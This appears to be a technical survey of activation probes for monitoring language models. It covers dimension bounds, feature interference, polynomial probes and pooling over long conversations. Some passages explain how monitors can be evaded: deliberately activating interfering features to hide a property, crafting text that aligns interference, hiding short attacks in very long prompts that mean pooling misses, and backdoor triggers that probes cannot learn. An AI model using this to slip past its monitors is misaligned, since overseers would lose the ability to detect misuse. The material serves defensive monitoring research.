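A linear probe may be able to read one parity from a layer but not others. Suppose n bits record which of n actions an agent took. Each subset of the actions has a parity, so there are 2^n parities. Jürgen Forster proved in 2002 that a representation needs at least 2^(n/2) dimensions for linear probes to read all of them, with one probe per parity.

Write N = 2^n, and let H be the N × N table with one row for each input and one column for each parity. An entry is +1 if the parity is even on that input and −1 if it is odd. The representation needs a vector for each input and a weight vector for each parity, such that every product of the two has the sign in the table. The smallest number of dimensions that allows this is the table's sign-rank. Hardt and Vijayaraghavan, in *Razborov Disjointness Lower Bound, Forster's Theorem*, give a short proof of the bound:

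1. Suppose d dimensions are enough. Applying an invertible linear map to all the input vectors, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves every score unchanged. Forster showed that some such map, followed by scaling every vector to length 1, spreads the inputs evenly. For each probe, the squares of its N scores then add up to N/d.
2. Over all N probes, the squares add up to N²/d. No score is larger than 1 in size, so the sizes of the scores add up to at least as much.
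3. Every score has the sign in H, so the total size equals the sum of each score times its entry in H. That sum is at most N times the spectral norm of H, which is the most that H can stretch any vector.
4. The rows of H are perpendicular to one another, so its spectral norm is √N. Therefore N²/d ≤ N√N, which gives d ≥ √N = 2^(n/2).

For 30 bits, this is 32,768 dimensions, including one for the probe's constant b. Linear probes cannot read every parity of 25 bits from a layer of width 5,120. Reading any single parity takes only one dimension if the model has computed it.

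Forster's bound applies when every probe must be right on every input. Bindua, Hatami and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank*, let each probe err on a share ε of inputs and use a different weight vector for each distribution of inputs. Then n^(O(√n log(1/ε))) dimensions are enough, which is far below Forster's 2^(n/2) when n is large. At 30 bits this result gives no saving, because n^√n alone is about 120 million, while 2^(n/2) is about 33,000. Their lower bound is only of order n, so it is an open question whether a few thousand dimensions could make all parities of 30 bits readable with a few errors.

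Parities are not a freak case. Ben-David, Eiron and Simon (2002), in *Limitations of Learning Via Embeddings in Euclidean Half Spaces*, showed that most families of properties resist linear reading, even families that are easy to learn in other ways. They measured ease of learning by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the properties in a family label in every possible way. For nearly all families of n properties on n inputs with VC dimension below 2c, the number of dimensions has to grow faster than

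n^(1 − 1/c − 1/2^c).

With a million inputs, a million properties and c = 10, this is about 250,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, compared with a million if each input had its own dimension. Allowing each probe a small share of errors barely changes the result.

The proof is a counting argument. With n points and n flat boundaries in r dimensions, only about 2^(2nr log n) different tables of labels are possible. The number of families with small VC dimension is 2 to a power close to n², so r has to be close to n, up to a logarithmic factor, to produce them all.

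Ben-David and colleagues point out that this result reveals little about any particular family. If most of the important families embed well, they ask, "who cares about the vast majority?" Many simple families do embed well. For 30 bits there are about 200 trillion properties of the form "these bits are 1 and those are 0", and linear probes can read all of them in 30 dimensions, because each property holds when the number of satisfied conditions reaches a threshold. Keyword rules have this form. *The Probe Paradigm* concludes more cautiously from its own worst-case results that auditing a complex generative model comprehensively might be hard even with full access to its internals.

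### Superposition and interference

Sign-rank allows any arrangement of the activations. Much research on language models makes a narrower assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, that a model stores each feature along its own direction. A feature is a property of the text, such as whether it mentions a dog, with a value z that is 0 when the feature is inactive. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates this hypothesis into two claims.

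Linear representation means that the activations are a sum over features,

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where a_j is the representation vector of feature j. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector b_i that recovers its value to within some error ε, so that |b_i · h − z_i| < ε. Substituting the first formula into the second gives the probe's reading:

b_i · h = z_i (b_i · a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (b_i · a_j).

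The first term is the signal, and the other terms are interference. When feature j is active, it adds b_i · a_j to the reading of feature i.

A linear probe can read features exactly even when their representation vectors are not perpendicular. Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). The probe vector (1, −1) gives 1 for cat and 0 for happy, and (0, 1) gives 0 for cat and 1 for happy, so both readings are exact. In larger constructions, Garg and colleagues make all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction, with each feature's probe vector almost perpendicular to its own representation vector. The direction of a probe's weights is therefore not necessarily the direction along which the model stores the property.

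When a model stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, some interference is unavoidable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example, with two yes-or-no features stored in one dimension as h = z₁ − z₂. Each feature is independently active with probability p. No linear function of h explains more than half of the variance of either feature. A ReLU estimates z₁ as max(0, h), which is wrong only when both features are active, so it explains nearly all of the variance in z₁ when features are rare.

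A monitor can do better than the linear figure because it does not have to reconstruct the feature's value. An alarm at h > ½ fires exactly when feature 1 is active and feature 2 is inactive, so its recall is 1 − p with a false positive rate of zero. But anyone who can deliberately activate feature 2 can hide feature 1 from this alarm completely.

### How many dimensions linear reading takes

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions d a layer needs to hold m features, of which at most k are active on any input. If any algorithm can be used to read the features, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover all of them exactly. This result comes from compressed sensing, a field of signal processing. The standard method finds the feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that could have produced the activations. This takes too much compute for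 a lightweight monitor. With a million features and a width of 4,096, each iteration of a typical solver takes at least 8 billion FLOPs, as much as a forward pass through a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

Linear probes need more dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that if one fixed set of probes is to read every feature on every input with at most k active, d has to be at least of order

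(k² / log k) · log(m/k),

and that order k² log m is enough. The number of features can thus grow exponentially with the width, but the number active at once can grow only a little faster than its square root.

The construction behind the second bound uses random unit vectors as both representation and probe vectors. In enough dimensions, any two of m such vectors are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product below ε/k, so the total interference from the k active features is less than ε.

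The lower bound is harder, because it has to cover every possible choice of vectors. The proof puts all the products b_i · a_j in an m × m table and runs as follows:

1. The table has rank at most d, because it comes from vectors with d dimensions. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, since each probe has to respond to its own feature.
2. Noga Alon showed in 2003 that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, then every group of m/(4k + 1) features must include a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
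3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks, implies that if every group of that size includes such a pair, there are many such pairs overall. Some probe must pick up more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those 2k contributions have the same sign. On an input where exactly those k features are active, they push the reading off by more than ε, although the probe's own feature is absent.

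The table gives the values of these formulas for a million features. The values leave out all constants and the effect of the error tolerance ε, so only their proportions mean much.

| Kind of reading | Formula | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, sufficient | k log(m/k) | about 115 | about 920 |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 500 | 20,000 |
| Linear, sufficient | k² log m | about 1,400 | about 138,000 |

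The constants affect whether the random construction saves any dimensions. With an error tolerance of ½, it needs about 4k² log m / ε² dimensions, which is 22,000 for k = 10 but 2.2 million for k = 100, more than giving every feature its own dimension. The figure of 20,000 is an extrapolation, because at a million features and k = 100 the theorem applies only if the error tolerance is above 2.2, which is larger than the features themselves. At a tolerance of ½, the theorem applies only up to k = 36. Probes that handle 100 active features must also handle 36, so the formula still gives a minimum of about 3,700 dimensions, up to constants.

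Monitors usually need only a yes or no, but Garg and colleagues show that this does not lower the required d by much. If each feature is 0 or 1, and each probe's score only has to exceed its threshold exactly when its feature is active, the same lower bound holds by almost the same argument. When d is too small, some probe picks up enough interference from k other features to raise a false alarm or miss its own feature. The theorem's stated condition is k < √m, but the way its proof uses Alon's result requires m to be above about 4k³. Adding a constant and a squashing function such as σ does not help either, because neither changes which of two inputs scores higher.

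### One property on ordinary inputs

These bounds apply to reading all the features at once. A single chosen feature can always have its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, so that a probe can read it without interference. Fifty misuse properties would take up 50 of a layer's 4,096 dimensions. But developers of monitors do not assign the dimensions. In the toy models that Shi and colleagues review, training gives the most important features their own dimensions, makes others share, and drops the least important. Importance here means importance for the model's training objective, which may have little to do with what a monitor needs.

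The bounds also concern the worst input. On typical inputs, some interfering features push a reading up and others push it down, so their effects partly cancel. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, derive a minimum for the average squared interference between two features,

(m − d) / (d(m − 1)),

which is close to 1/d when m is much larger than d. The typical interference from one active feature is then about 1/√d. If k active features push in random directions, the total is typically about √(k/d). If they all push the same way, it is k/√d.

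At a width of d = 4,096, 1/√d is 1/64. With 100 active features, interference on a typical input is about 0.16, but it reaches 1.56 if every feature's contribution has the same sign. For a yes-or-no feature with a threshold of ½, typical interference gives a false positive rate of roughly 0.07%, assuming the interference is normally distributed. Aligned interference causes a false positive every time, or a miss if the signs are reversed. An attacker who can search for text that activates the right features can produce interference closer to the aligned case.

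Random codes, which give every feature a random direction, come very close to the minimum possible average squared interference, and trained models do slightly worse. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published sets of feature directions from trained models, most of them from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into sums of a few learned directions. Their average squared interference was 0.6% to 20% above the minimum. In all 40 sets, some feature became impossible for any linear rule to recover reliably with 4 to 40 fewer active features than in comparable random codes. Autoencoders trained on randomly initialized copies of a model stayed close to the minimum, so the extra interference comes from what the model has learned.

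Some of that interference may be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. The networks placed related words close together, so the presence of "December" increased the reading for "Christmas". This improves accuracy on average because the two words often occur together. A misuse probe could similarly gain accuracy from features that usually accompany misuse, but it could also raise false alarms when those features appear without misuse, as when a security researcher discusses malware.

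### Whether trained models keep properties readable

Within the theoretical limits set by a layer's width, what the layer holds depends on training. Carmichael tested 26 models for one subtle property, whether the model's next-token prediction is worse than its confidence suggests. The score is the rank correlation between a linear probe's output and the model's loss on each token, after controlling for the model's confidence and the norm of its activation vector. A score of zero means the probe adds nothing to those two measures, and Carmichael treats anything up to 0.15 as no reliable detection.

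Removing the effect of confidence eliminated 60% of the raw signal on average across 14 models. For GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, it lowered the correlation from 0.51 to 0.29. A probe that looks successful may thus be reading something that the model's output already reveals.

The remaining signal varied sharply between otherwise similar models. The table gives examples from three model families and a single Mistral model, along with the number of layers and attention heads in each model. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that draw on earlier tokens.

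| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.093 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.313 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 0.296 |

The Pythia models are the best evidence, because their developers trained all of them on the same data in nearly the same way. Both sizes with 24 layers and 16 heads lost the signal, as did a second version of the 1.4B model trained on data without duplicates. The six other sizes kept it, with scores from 0.21 to 0.38. Size alone does not explain this, since the 1B model kept the signal and falls between the two sizes that lost it. No other Pythia size has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of depth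 from that of the number of heads.

The training recipe also matters across model families. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and number of layers and heads, yet the signal persisted only in Mistral. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 0.263, almost three times as much as Llama 3.2 3B. These comparisons do not isolate a cause, because the families differ in both data and training methods.

The models that lost the signal had it early in training. Carmichael followed two Pythia models of the same width through training. After 1,000 steps, the 1.4B model scored 0.314, about as high as the 1B model had at its first checkpoint. Both fell below 0.15 around step 16,000. The 1B model recovered and finished at 0.246, while the 1.4B model ended at 0.106, even though it by then predicted text better than the 1B model. Developers who rely on a probe therefore have to retest it as training continues, and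 cannot assume that a more capable model will be easier to read.

Where the signal survived, it was modestly useful. A probe trained on Wikipedia text and applied to question answering caught about one in eight of the confident errors that a check of the model's confidence missed, while flagging 20% of answers. Misuse is a different kind of property from error, and a model may still represent a request for malware clearly even if a linear probe can't detect the model's own errors.

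A low linear score could also mean that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum cannot use, as with XOR. Carmichael tested this with small non-linear probes with one hidden layer. On the models that had lost the signal, these probes raised the score by at most 0.043, to no more than 0.172, which is still below the score of every Pythia model that kept the signal.

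## What non-linear probes add

A single multiplication lets a probe compute XOR, which a linear probe cannot. In the file-deletion example, with x₁ for the user's request and x₂ for the agent's deletion, the score

x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

is 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The model no longer has to do the non-linear step, because the probe does it. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, hid two bits in random directions of a 64-dimensional space. A linear probe for whether the bits were equal stayed at chance, while a probe with product terms was always right.

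### Parity and polynomial degree

The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, so the XOR score has degree two. A polynomial's sign gives the parity of n bits if the polynomial is positive when the number of ones is even and negative when it is odd. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in the 1960s that such a polynomial must have degree at least n. *Polynomials that Sign Represent Parity and Descartes' Rule of Signs* (Basu, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2018) gives a short proof.

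1. A bit equals its own square, so replacing every power of a bit with the bit itself changes none of P's values and adds no terms.
2. Collecting the terms that contain x_n gives P = Q₀ + x_n Q₁, where Q₀ and Q₁ use only the other n − 1 bits.
3. Setting x_n = 0 leaves Q₀, so the sign of Q₀ gives the parity of n − 1 bits. Setting x_n = 1 flips the parity, so Q₀ + Q₁ has the opposite sign to Q₀. Then Q₁ also has the opposite sign, and −Q₁ gives the same parity.
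4. P therefore needs twice as many terms as a polynomial for n − 1 bits. One bit takes two terms, a constant and x₁, so n bits take 2^n. That is every possible term, including the product of all n bits.

If a layer stores only the n input bits, each along its own direction, a probe that is a polynomial of degree ℓ in the activations has degree at most ℓ in the bits. A probe of degree below n must therefore get the parity of at least one input wrong. This is only a worst-case limit, since a probe of degree n − 1 can be right on every input but one.

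A high degree does not have to mean much arithmetic. The product

(1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂) … (1 − 2x_n)

is 1 for even parity and −1 for odd. A probe can compute it with n linear readings and n − 1 multiplications, which for 30 bits at width 5,120 takes about 300,000 FLOPs. The hard part is finding the right factors from labeled examples.

### The cost of unrestricted products

A developer who doesn't know which activations to multiply could give the probe every product up to degree ℓ. A polynomial of degree at most ℓ in d activations has C(d + ℓ, ℓ) coefficients, the number of ways to choose ℓ items from d + ℓ.

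| Degree | Coefficients at width 4,096 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,097 |
| 2 | about 8.4 million |
| 3 | about 11.5 billion |
| 4 | about 12 trillion |

A degree-three polynomial probe has more coefficients than a separate text monitor with 4 billion parameters. A quadratic probe is practical to run, at roughly 17 million FLOPs per token, but it needs too much data. It is a linear probe on all the pairwise products of activations, so it can typically fit about 8.4 million examples even if their labels are random, and labeled safety datasets are far smaller than that.

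The usual solution is to allow only a few products, each of two linear readings:

s = α₁(u₁ · h)(v₁ · h) + … + α_R(u_R · h)(v_R · h) + w · h + b.

The number of products, R, is the probe's rank. A rank-one probe at width 4,096 has about 12,000 weights. The main alternative is a small neural network, which takes a weighted sum of the outputs of K ReLU units.

### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

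Lee and Kondor offer a theoretical reason to prefer polynomials. A language model's last step multiplies its final activations h by a matrix Λ to get one score per token in the vocabulary. Suppose a second model, with activations h′ and matrix Λ′, gives the same scores on every input, so Λ′h′ = Λh. If Λ′ has full rank, no two values of h′ give the same scores, and solving for h′ gives a linear function of h. If the last step also adds constants, the relation can include a shift, making it an affine map, h′ = Ah + t.

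If two models' activations differ only by an invertible affine map, a property that a probe can read from one model should be readable from the other by a probe of the same kind. Lee and Kondor therefore require a family of probes to be stable, meaning that composing any probe in the family with an invertible affine map gives another probe in the family. They also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space, so that weighted sums of its probes stay in the family and finitely many coefficients describe each probe. Apart from the family that contains only the zero function, the only families of continuous functions that meet both conditions are the polynomials of degree at most ℓ, for some ℓ. For example, shifting x² by t gives x² + 2tx + t², which still has degree two. Shifting a ReLU moves its kink, so a stable family containing a ReLU would need ReLUs with kinks at every point,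 and no finite-dimensional space contains them all.

The theorem offers limited guidance for building monitors. It concerns the final layer, while probes usually read a middle one, where Lee and Kondor acknowledge that other symmetries may apply. The result also depends heavily on requiring the probes to form a linear space. Low-rank quadratic probes do not, because the sum of two rank-one probes can have rank two. They are stable under affine maps, but so are small neural networks with K units, whose first layer can absorb the map. The theory still gives a reason to avoid probes tied to individual coordinates. When Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates in a synthetic task, a probe restricted to its original 50 products did far worse than predicting the average.

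### An experiment on grammatical agreement

Lee and Kondor tested whether low-rank products can detect if a subject and verb agree in number, which is a form of XOR. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties on annotated English text and applied each probe to the activations of both the subject and the verb. A second classifier then used the resulting 60 scores to predict agreement. The table gives this classifier's AUROC on three Pythia models.

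| Model | Linear | All products | One product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

A classifier using one product of two weighted sums improved on the linear classifier by 16.8 to 20.0 points. The classifier with all products did worse because it overfitted. Its AUROC was at least 0.995 on the 4,000 training pairs.

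The result depends on the probes that supplied the scores. Products helped most when they combined scores from supervised probes that had already isolated grammatical number. When Lee and Kondor multiplied raw activations instead, the products added only 3 to 9 points over a linear probe, and the AUROC never exceeded 0.723.

The subject and verb in each pair also came from different sentences. This stopped the classifier from using clues about the sentence, but it also removed any need for the model to compute whether the two words agreed. In a real sentence, the model may already have computed this, and a linear probe might then be enough. The experiment does not show how much products help with properties that were not chosen for being products, in larger models, or at the low false-positive rates that monitors need.

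In a second test, which was closer to monitoring, Lee and Kondor generated 2,000 responses with Qwen 2.5 7B and looked for mismatches, where the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Using one score for risk and one for refusal, a linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.906, while the product of the two scores reached 0.976. The probes that produced these scores were both nearly perfect, so a developer could also have compared their two alarms with a fixed rule.

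Low-rank products do not generally reproduce what a model's layers compute. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) examines 36 feed-forward blocks, the parts of a model's layers that process each token separately. Adding 16 products to the best linear approximation of a block typically explained less than an additional 1 percent of the variance in its output, and at most 13 percent.

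### Directions that a set of probes cannot see

Suppose a developer runs k linear probes on a layer of width d. Moving the activations in any direction perpendicular to all k weight vectors leaves every score unchanged. Lee and Kondor call the set of these directions the probe-invisible subspace. It has at least d − k dimensions, which is at least 4,046 for 50 probes on a layer of width 4,096. Multiplying the probes' scores together gives no information about this subspace, because identical scores give identical products. The score of a rank-one quadratic probe on the raw activations depends on only three directions, u, v and w.

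Much of what the probes miss may be irrelevant to misuse. To estimate whether existing probes cover a new property, Lee and Kondor train a probe for that property and measure the share of its squared weight length that lies in directions the existing probes measure. They tested this on 13 probes by removing one at a time, keeping only the part of it that the other 12 covered, and transferring that part to three other models. For sentiment, the covered share was 0.3%, and detection fell to about chance. For jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training), the share was 16%, and the AUROC was still about 0.93. For privacy violations, the share was 21%, but the AUROC was only about 0.46. A very low share is a useful warning of poor coverage, but a higher share does not guarantee good coverage.

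### Adding terms only when needed

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a polynomial probe that can stop early on easy inputs. Its score is

s = b + w · z + Σ_k Σ_r λ_{k,r} (u_{k,r} · z)^k,

where z is the average of the activations over a prompt's tokens, k runs from 2 to the maximum degree, and r runs from 1 to R. Powers of single readings can also express products, because ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4.

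Training starts with an ordinary linear probe, then freezes its weights and fits the degree-two terms to reduce the remaining loss. It repeats this for each higher degree, so stopping after any degree leaves a working classifier. In use, the monitor turns the linear score into a probability and stops if the probability is below a cutoff τ or above 1 − τ. Otherwise it adds the next degree and checks again.

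Oldfield and colleagues tested probes of degree five with R = 64 on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many written to evade detection. The table gives F1 scores as percentages. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct).

| Watched model | Linear | Quadratic | Neural network | Degree five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
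| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear one by 0.04 to 1.35 points, small differences for a test set of this size. The gains were larger for some kinds of harm. On Gemma, accuracy rose by almost 10 points for requests involving individuals' private information and for those involving social stereotypes. Going beyond degree five helped little. Probes with R = 1 often failed to beat linear ones, so detecting harmful prompts seems to require more than one interaction.

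With early stopping, the polynomial probe often matched its full performance while using only slightly more weights per prompt than a linear probe. But the absolute saving in compute is tiny. On Gemma, the full probe has about 1.4 million weights and runs once per prompt because its input is an average, so it uses about 2.8 million FLOPs per prompt. Gemma uses about 54 billion FLOPs to process a single token.

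### Reading a property or learning it

A powerful enough probe can work out a property from any activations that preserve the text, even if the model never computed that property, so the probe's success reveals little about the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows an extreme version of this problem in research that matches a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm. It proves that, under mild conditions, unrestricted non-linear maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights matched an algorithm perfectly even though they could not do the task.

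*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label each word with its part of speech, using activations from the early language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be a verb. The model can't have computed these labels, so a probe can only memorize them.

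A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's advantage of 0.1 points on the real task could therefore come from memorizing words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

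A monitor does not have to meet this standard. If a probe reliably detects requests for malware in new data, it does not matter whether it reads the model's own judgment or computes one itself. Memorization is still a concern, because a probe that has memorized suspicious words can fail when an attacker uses different ones.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) suggests a comparison better suited to monitors, which keeps the real task but removes the context from the activations, so that the probe can use only the identity of the word. Lee and Kondor made a similar check with a classifier that uses only word frequencies. For jailbreaking, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.934 for a probe transferred from another model. For toxicity, the probe scored higher (0.951 to 0.904), and the gap widened when toxic and harmless examples used similar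 vocabulary (0.852 to 0.706).

Linear probes can also rely on such shortcuts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, on an independent set of prompts, linear probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. In the WildGuardMix experiments, every type of probe scored 9 to 13 F1 points lower on the test set than on held-out training data. These drops were far larger than the differences between probe types.

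Extra terms can still help on unfamiliar data. Oldfield and colleagues applied their Gemma probes to ToxicChat, a dataset of real user prompts, without retraining. The degree-five probe caught 82% of toxic prompts and flagged 8% of harmless ones, compared with 79% and 13% for the linear probe. An 8% false-positive rate is too high for blocking replies, though some of the false alarms occur because ToxicChat and the training data define harm differently.

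Non-linear probes also depend more on chance in training than linear probes do. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that their performance varies considerably with the random starting weights. In that paper, training many copies and keeping those that did best on validation data also improved results on separate test data.

Another option is to learn the non-linear step without labels. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained a sparse autoencoder with about 512,000 features on GPT-4o's activations. They used labeled examples to select around 1,000 features and fit a linear probe to each feature's highest value in the passage. These probes beat probes on raw activations. A feature is active when its value exceeds a fixed threshold, regardless of the other features, so a monitor can compute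 only the selected ones.

A more flexible probe does not help if training cannot find the right weights. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers models that misbehave when the input matches a secret trigger. If the trigger works like a pseudorandom function, a small neural network could represent it, but no feasible amount of training data would let a probe beat guessing on new inputs. This argument assumes that the activations do not already reveal whether the trigger is present. A model that acts on the trigger has to compute this, and if a layer stores the result along one direction, a linear probe can read it.

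## How probes combine evidence across a long conversation

A probe computes a score for each token from one vector of activations, so for a conversation of a million tokens it has to combine a million scores into one decision. The rule for combining them, called pooling, adds very little computation, but it can determine whether a probe catches nearly all of the attacks hidden in long prompts or nearly none.

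### Six pooling rules

Let z_t = w · h_t + b be a linear probe's score for token t, and let n be the number of tokens. The table lists the main rules for combining these scores and what each rule must store between tokens.

| Rule | Score for the conversation | Stored between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (z₁ + … + z_n) / n | a sum and a count |
| Exponential moving average | highest E_t, where E_t = αz_t + (1 − α)E_{t−1} | E_t and the highest value so far |
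| Attention | Σ e^(q·h_t) (v·h_t) / Σ e^(q·h_t) | two sums |
| Maximum | highest z_t | the highest value so far |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest (z_{t−m+1} + … + z_t) / m | the last m scores and the highest mean so far |
| Recurrent state | r · c_n, where c_t = (1 − g_t)c_{t−1} + g_t u_t | the vector c_t |

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used the exponential moving average, with α = ½, because harmful content can be such a small part of a long input that noise hides it in the mean. In the attention rule, q and v are learned vectors, and q determines how much weight each token gets. A probe usually has several such pairs, called heads, and adds up their results. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, also tested a simpler version that weights each token by e^(z_t/φ), where z_t is the token's own score. The result is close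 to the mean when φ is large and close to the maximum when φ is small.

In the recurrent rule, the probe computes a candidate vector u_t and a vector of gates g_t from each token's activations. A gate near 0 keeps the old value in c, and a gate near 1 replaces it with the new value from u_t. Alfano and colleagues use a probe of this type. A recurrent probe's score can depend on the order of events, whereas the mean, maximum and attention rules give the same score if the token vectors are shuffled.

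A probe that scores single tokens is hard to train when each conversation has only one label. Two conversations may open with the same harmless text before one turns harmful. If every token counts equally, training pushes the scores on the shared opening toward 50%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* weights each token's loss in proportion to e^(z/τ), where z is the token's smoothed score and τ is a constant, so tokens that already look harmless count for little and a confident false alarm counts heavily. The smoothing is a rolling mean over 16 tokens, which keeps one stray high score from flagging a conversation. In use, the probe replaces the rolling mean with an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number instead of 16.

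### Fifty harmful tokens in a million

Suppose a prompt has 1,000,000 tokens whose scores are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attack raises the scores of 50 consecutive tokens by 4. Each rule's threshold allows a 5% false-positive rate per prompt.

If the probe averages its scores over all tokens, the attack raises the mean by 50 · 4 / 1,000,000 = 0.0002. The standard deviation of the mean is 1/√1,000,000 = 0.001, so the shift is only 0.2 standard deviations, and the probe misses the attack about 93% of the time. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the same attack would shift the mean by 6.3 standard deviations.

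Taking the maximum score flags a conversation if any token exceeds the threshold. Because any of a million tokens could cause a false alarm, the chance of each doing so must be kept to about 0.00000005, which puts the threshold near 5.3. A typical harmful token scores only 4, but each of the 50 harmful tokens has about a 9% chance of exceeding the threshold, so at least one does 99% of the time.

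With the *maximum of rolling means*, averaging 10 harmful tokens leaves the signal at 4 but reduces the noise to 1/√10, so the signal is 4√10, or about 12.6, standard deviations. There are no more windows than tokens, so the threshold is still at most about 5.3.

An exponential moving average with α = ½ reduces noise as much as a window of three tokens does, which gives a signal of 6.9. The table also shows results for an attack of only 10 tokens.

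| Rule | Signal | Threshold | Recall, 50 tokens | Recall, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 1.6 | 7% | 5% |
| Maximum | 4 | 5.3 | 99% | 62% |
| Exponential moving average | 6.9 | 5.3 | over 99% | over 94% |
| Rolling mean over 10 | 12.6 | 5.3 | over 99% | over 99% |

The signal and threshold are in standard deviations of each rule's own noise, and the signal is for the 50-token attack.

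The rolling mean works only if the harmful tokens are close together. If the 50 tokens are at least 10 positions apart, each window contains at most one, and the signal falls to 4/√10, or about 1.3. The rolling mean is then barely better than chance, while the maximum still catches 99% of attacks. The window can also be too long. For a run of 50 harmful tokens, the signal rises as 4√m until the window length m reaches 50, then falls as 200/√m, dropping below 5.3 at a window of about 1,400.

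### Correlated tokens

Real token scores are not independent, because the activations for neighboring tokens reflect much of the same text. Suppose the noise comes in blocks of 10 tokens that share one value, and the attack fills five blocks. A million tokens then provide only 100,000 independent chances for a false alarm, which lowers the threshold for the maximum from 5.3 to 4.9. But the attack also has only five independent chances to exceed the threshold, so recall falls from 99% to 64%.

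When noise is identical across each block of 10 tokens, a 10-token rolling mean has no advantage over single-token scores. Averaging identical noise does not reduce it, so the highest rolling mean equals the highest token score. A 50-token window would average five independent blocks and give a signal of 4√5, or about 8.9. Windows therefore have to be longer than the stretch over which scores are correlated.

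Correlation across a whole conversation hurts the mean most. A harmless discussion of computer security might raise every token's score a little, and a longer prompt would not average out this shared shift. If the shift varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.1, that is far more than the 0.001 from token noise, and the attack moves the mean by 0.002 standard deviations instead of 0.2.

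### Short training prompts and long attacks

The best evidence on real prompts comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which Google DeepMind published in January 2026. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training set had 3,175 examples, all short except for 41 multi-turn attacks. They chose each probe's threshold using short prompts. They trained 100 copies of each probe, and the results below are for the copy that did best on validation data.

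The long test prompts were mostly code from public repositories. In the attacks, a harmful request appeared at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

All the designs in the table except the two linear probes first pass each token's activations through a small neural network. The probes labeled "maximum" take each head's highest score and add these up. The selected probe computes attention-weighted means over windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest.

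| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
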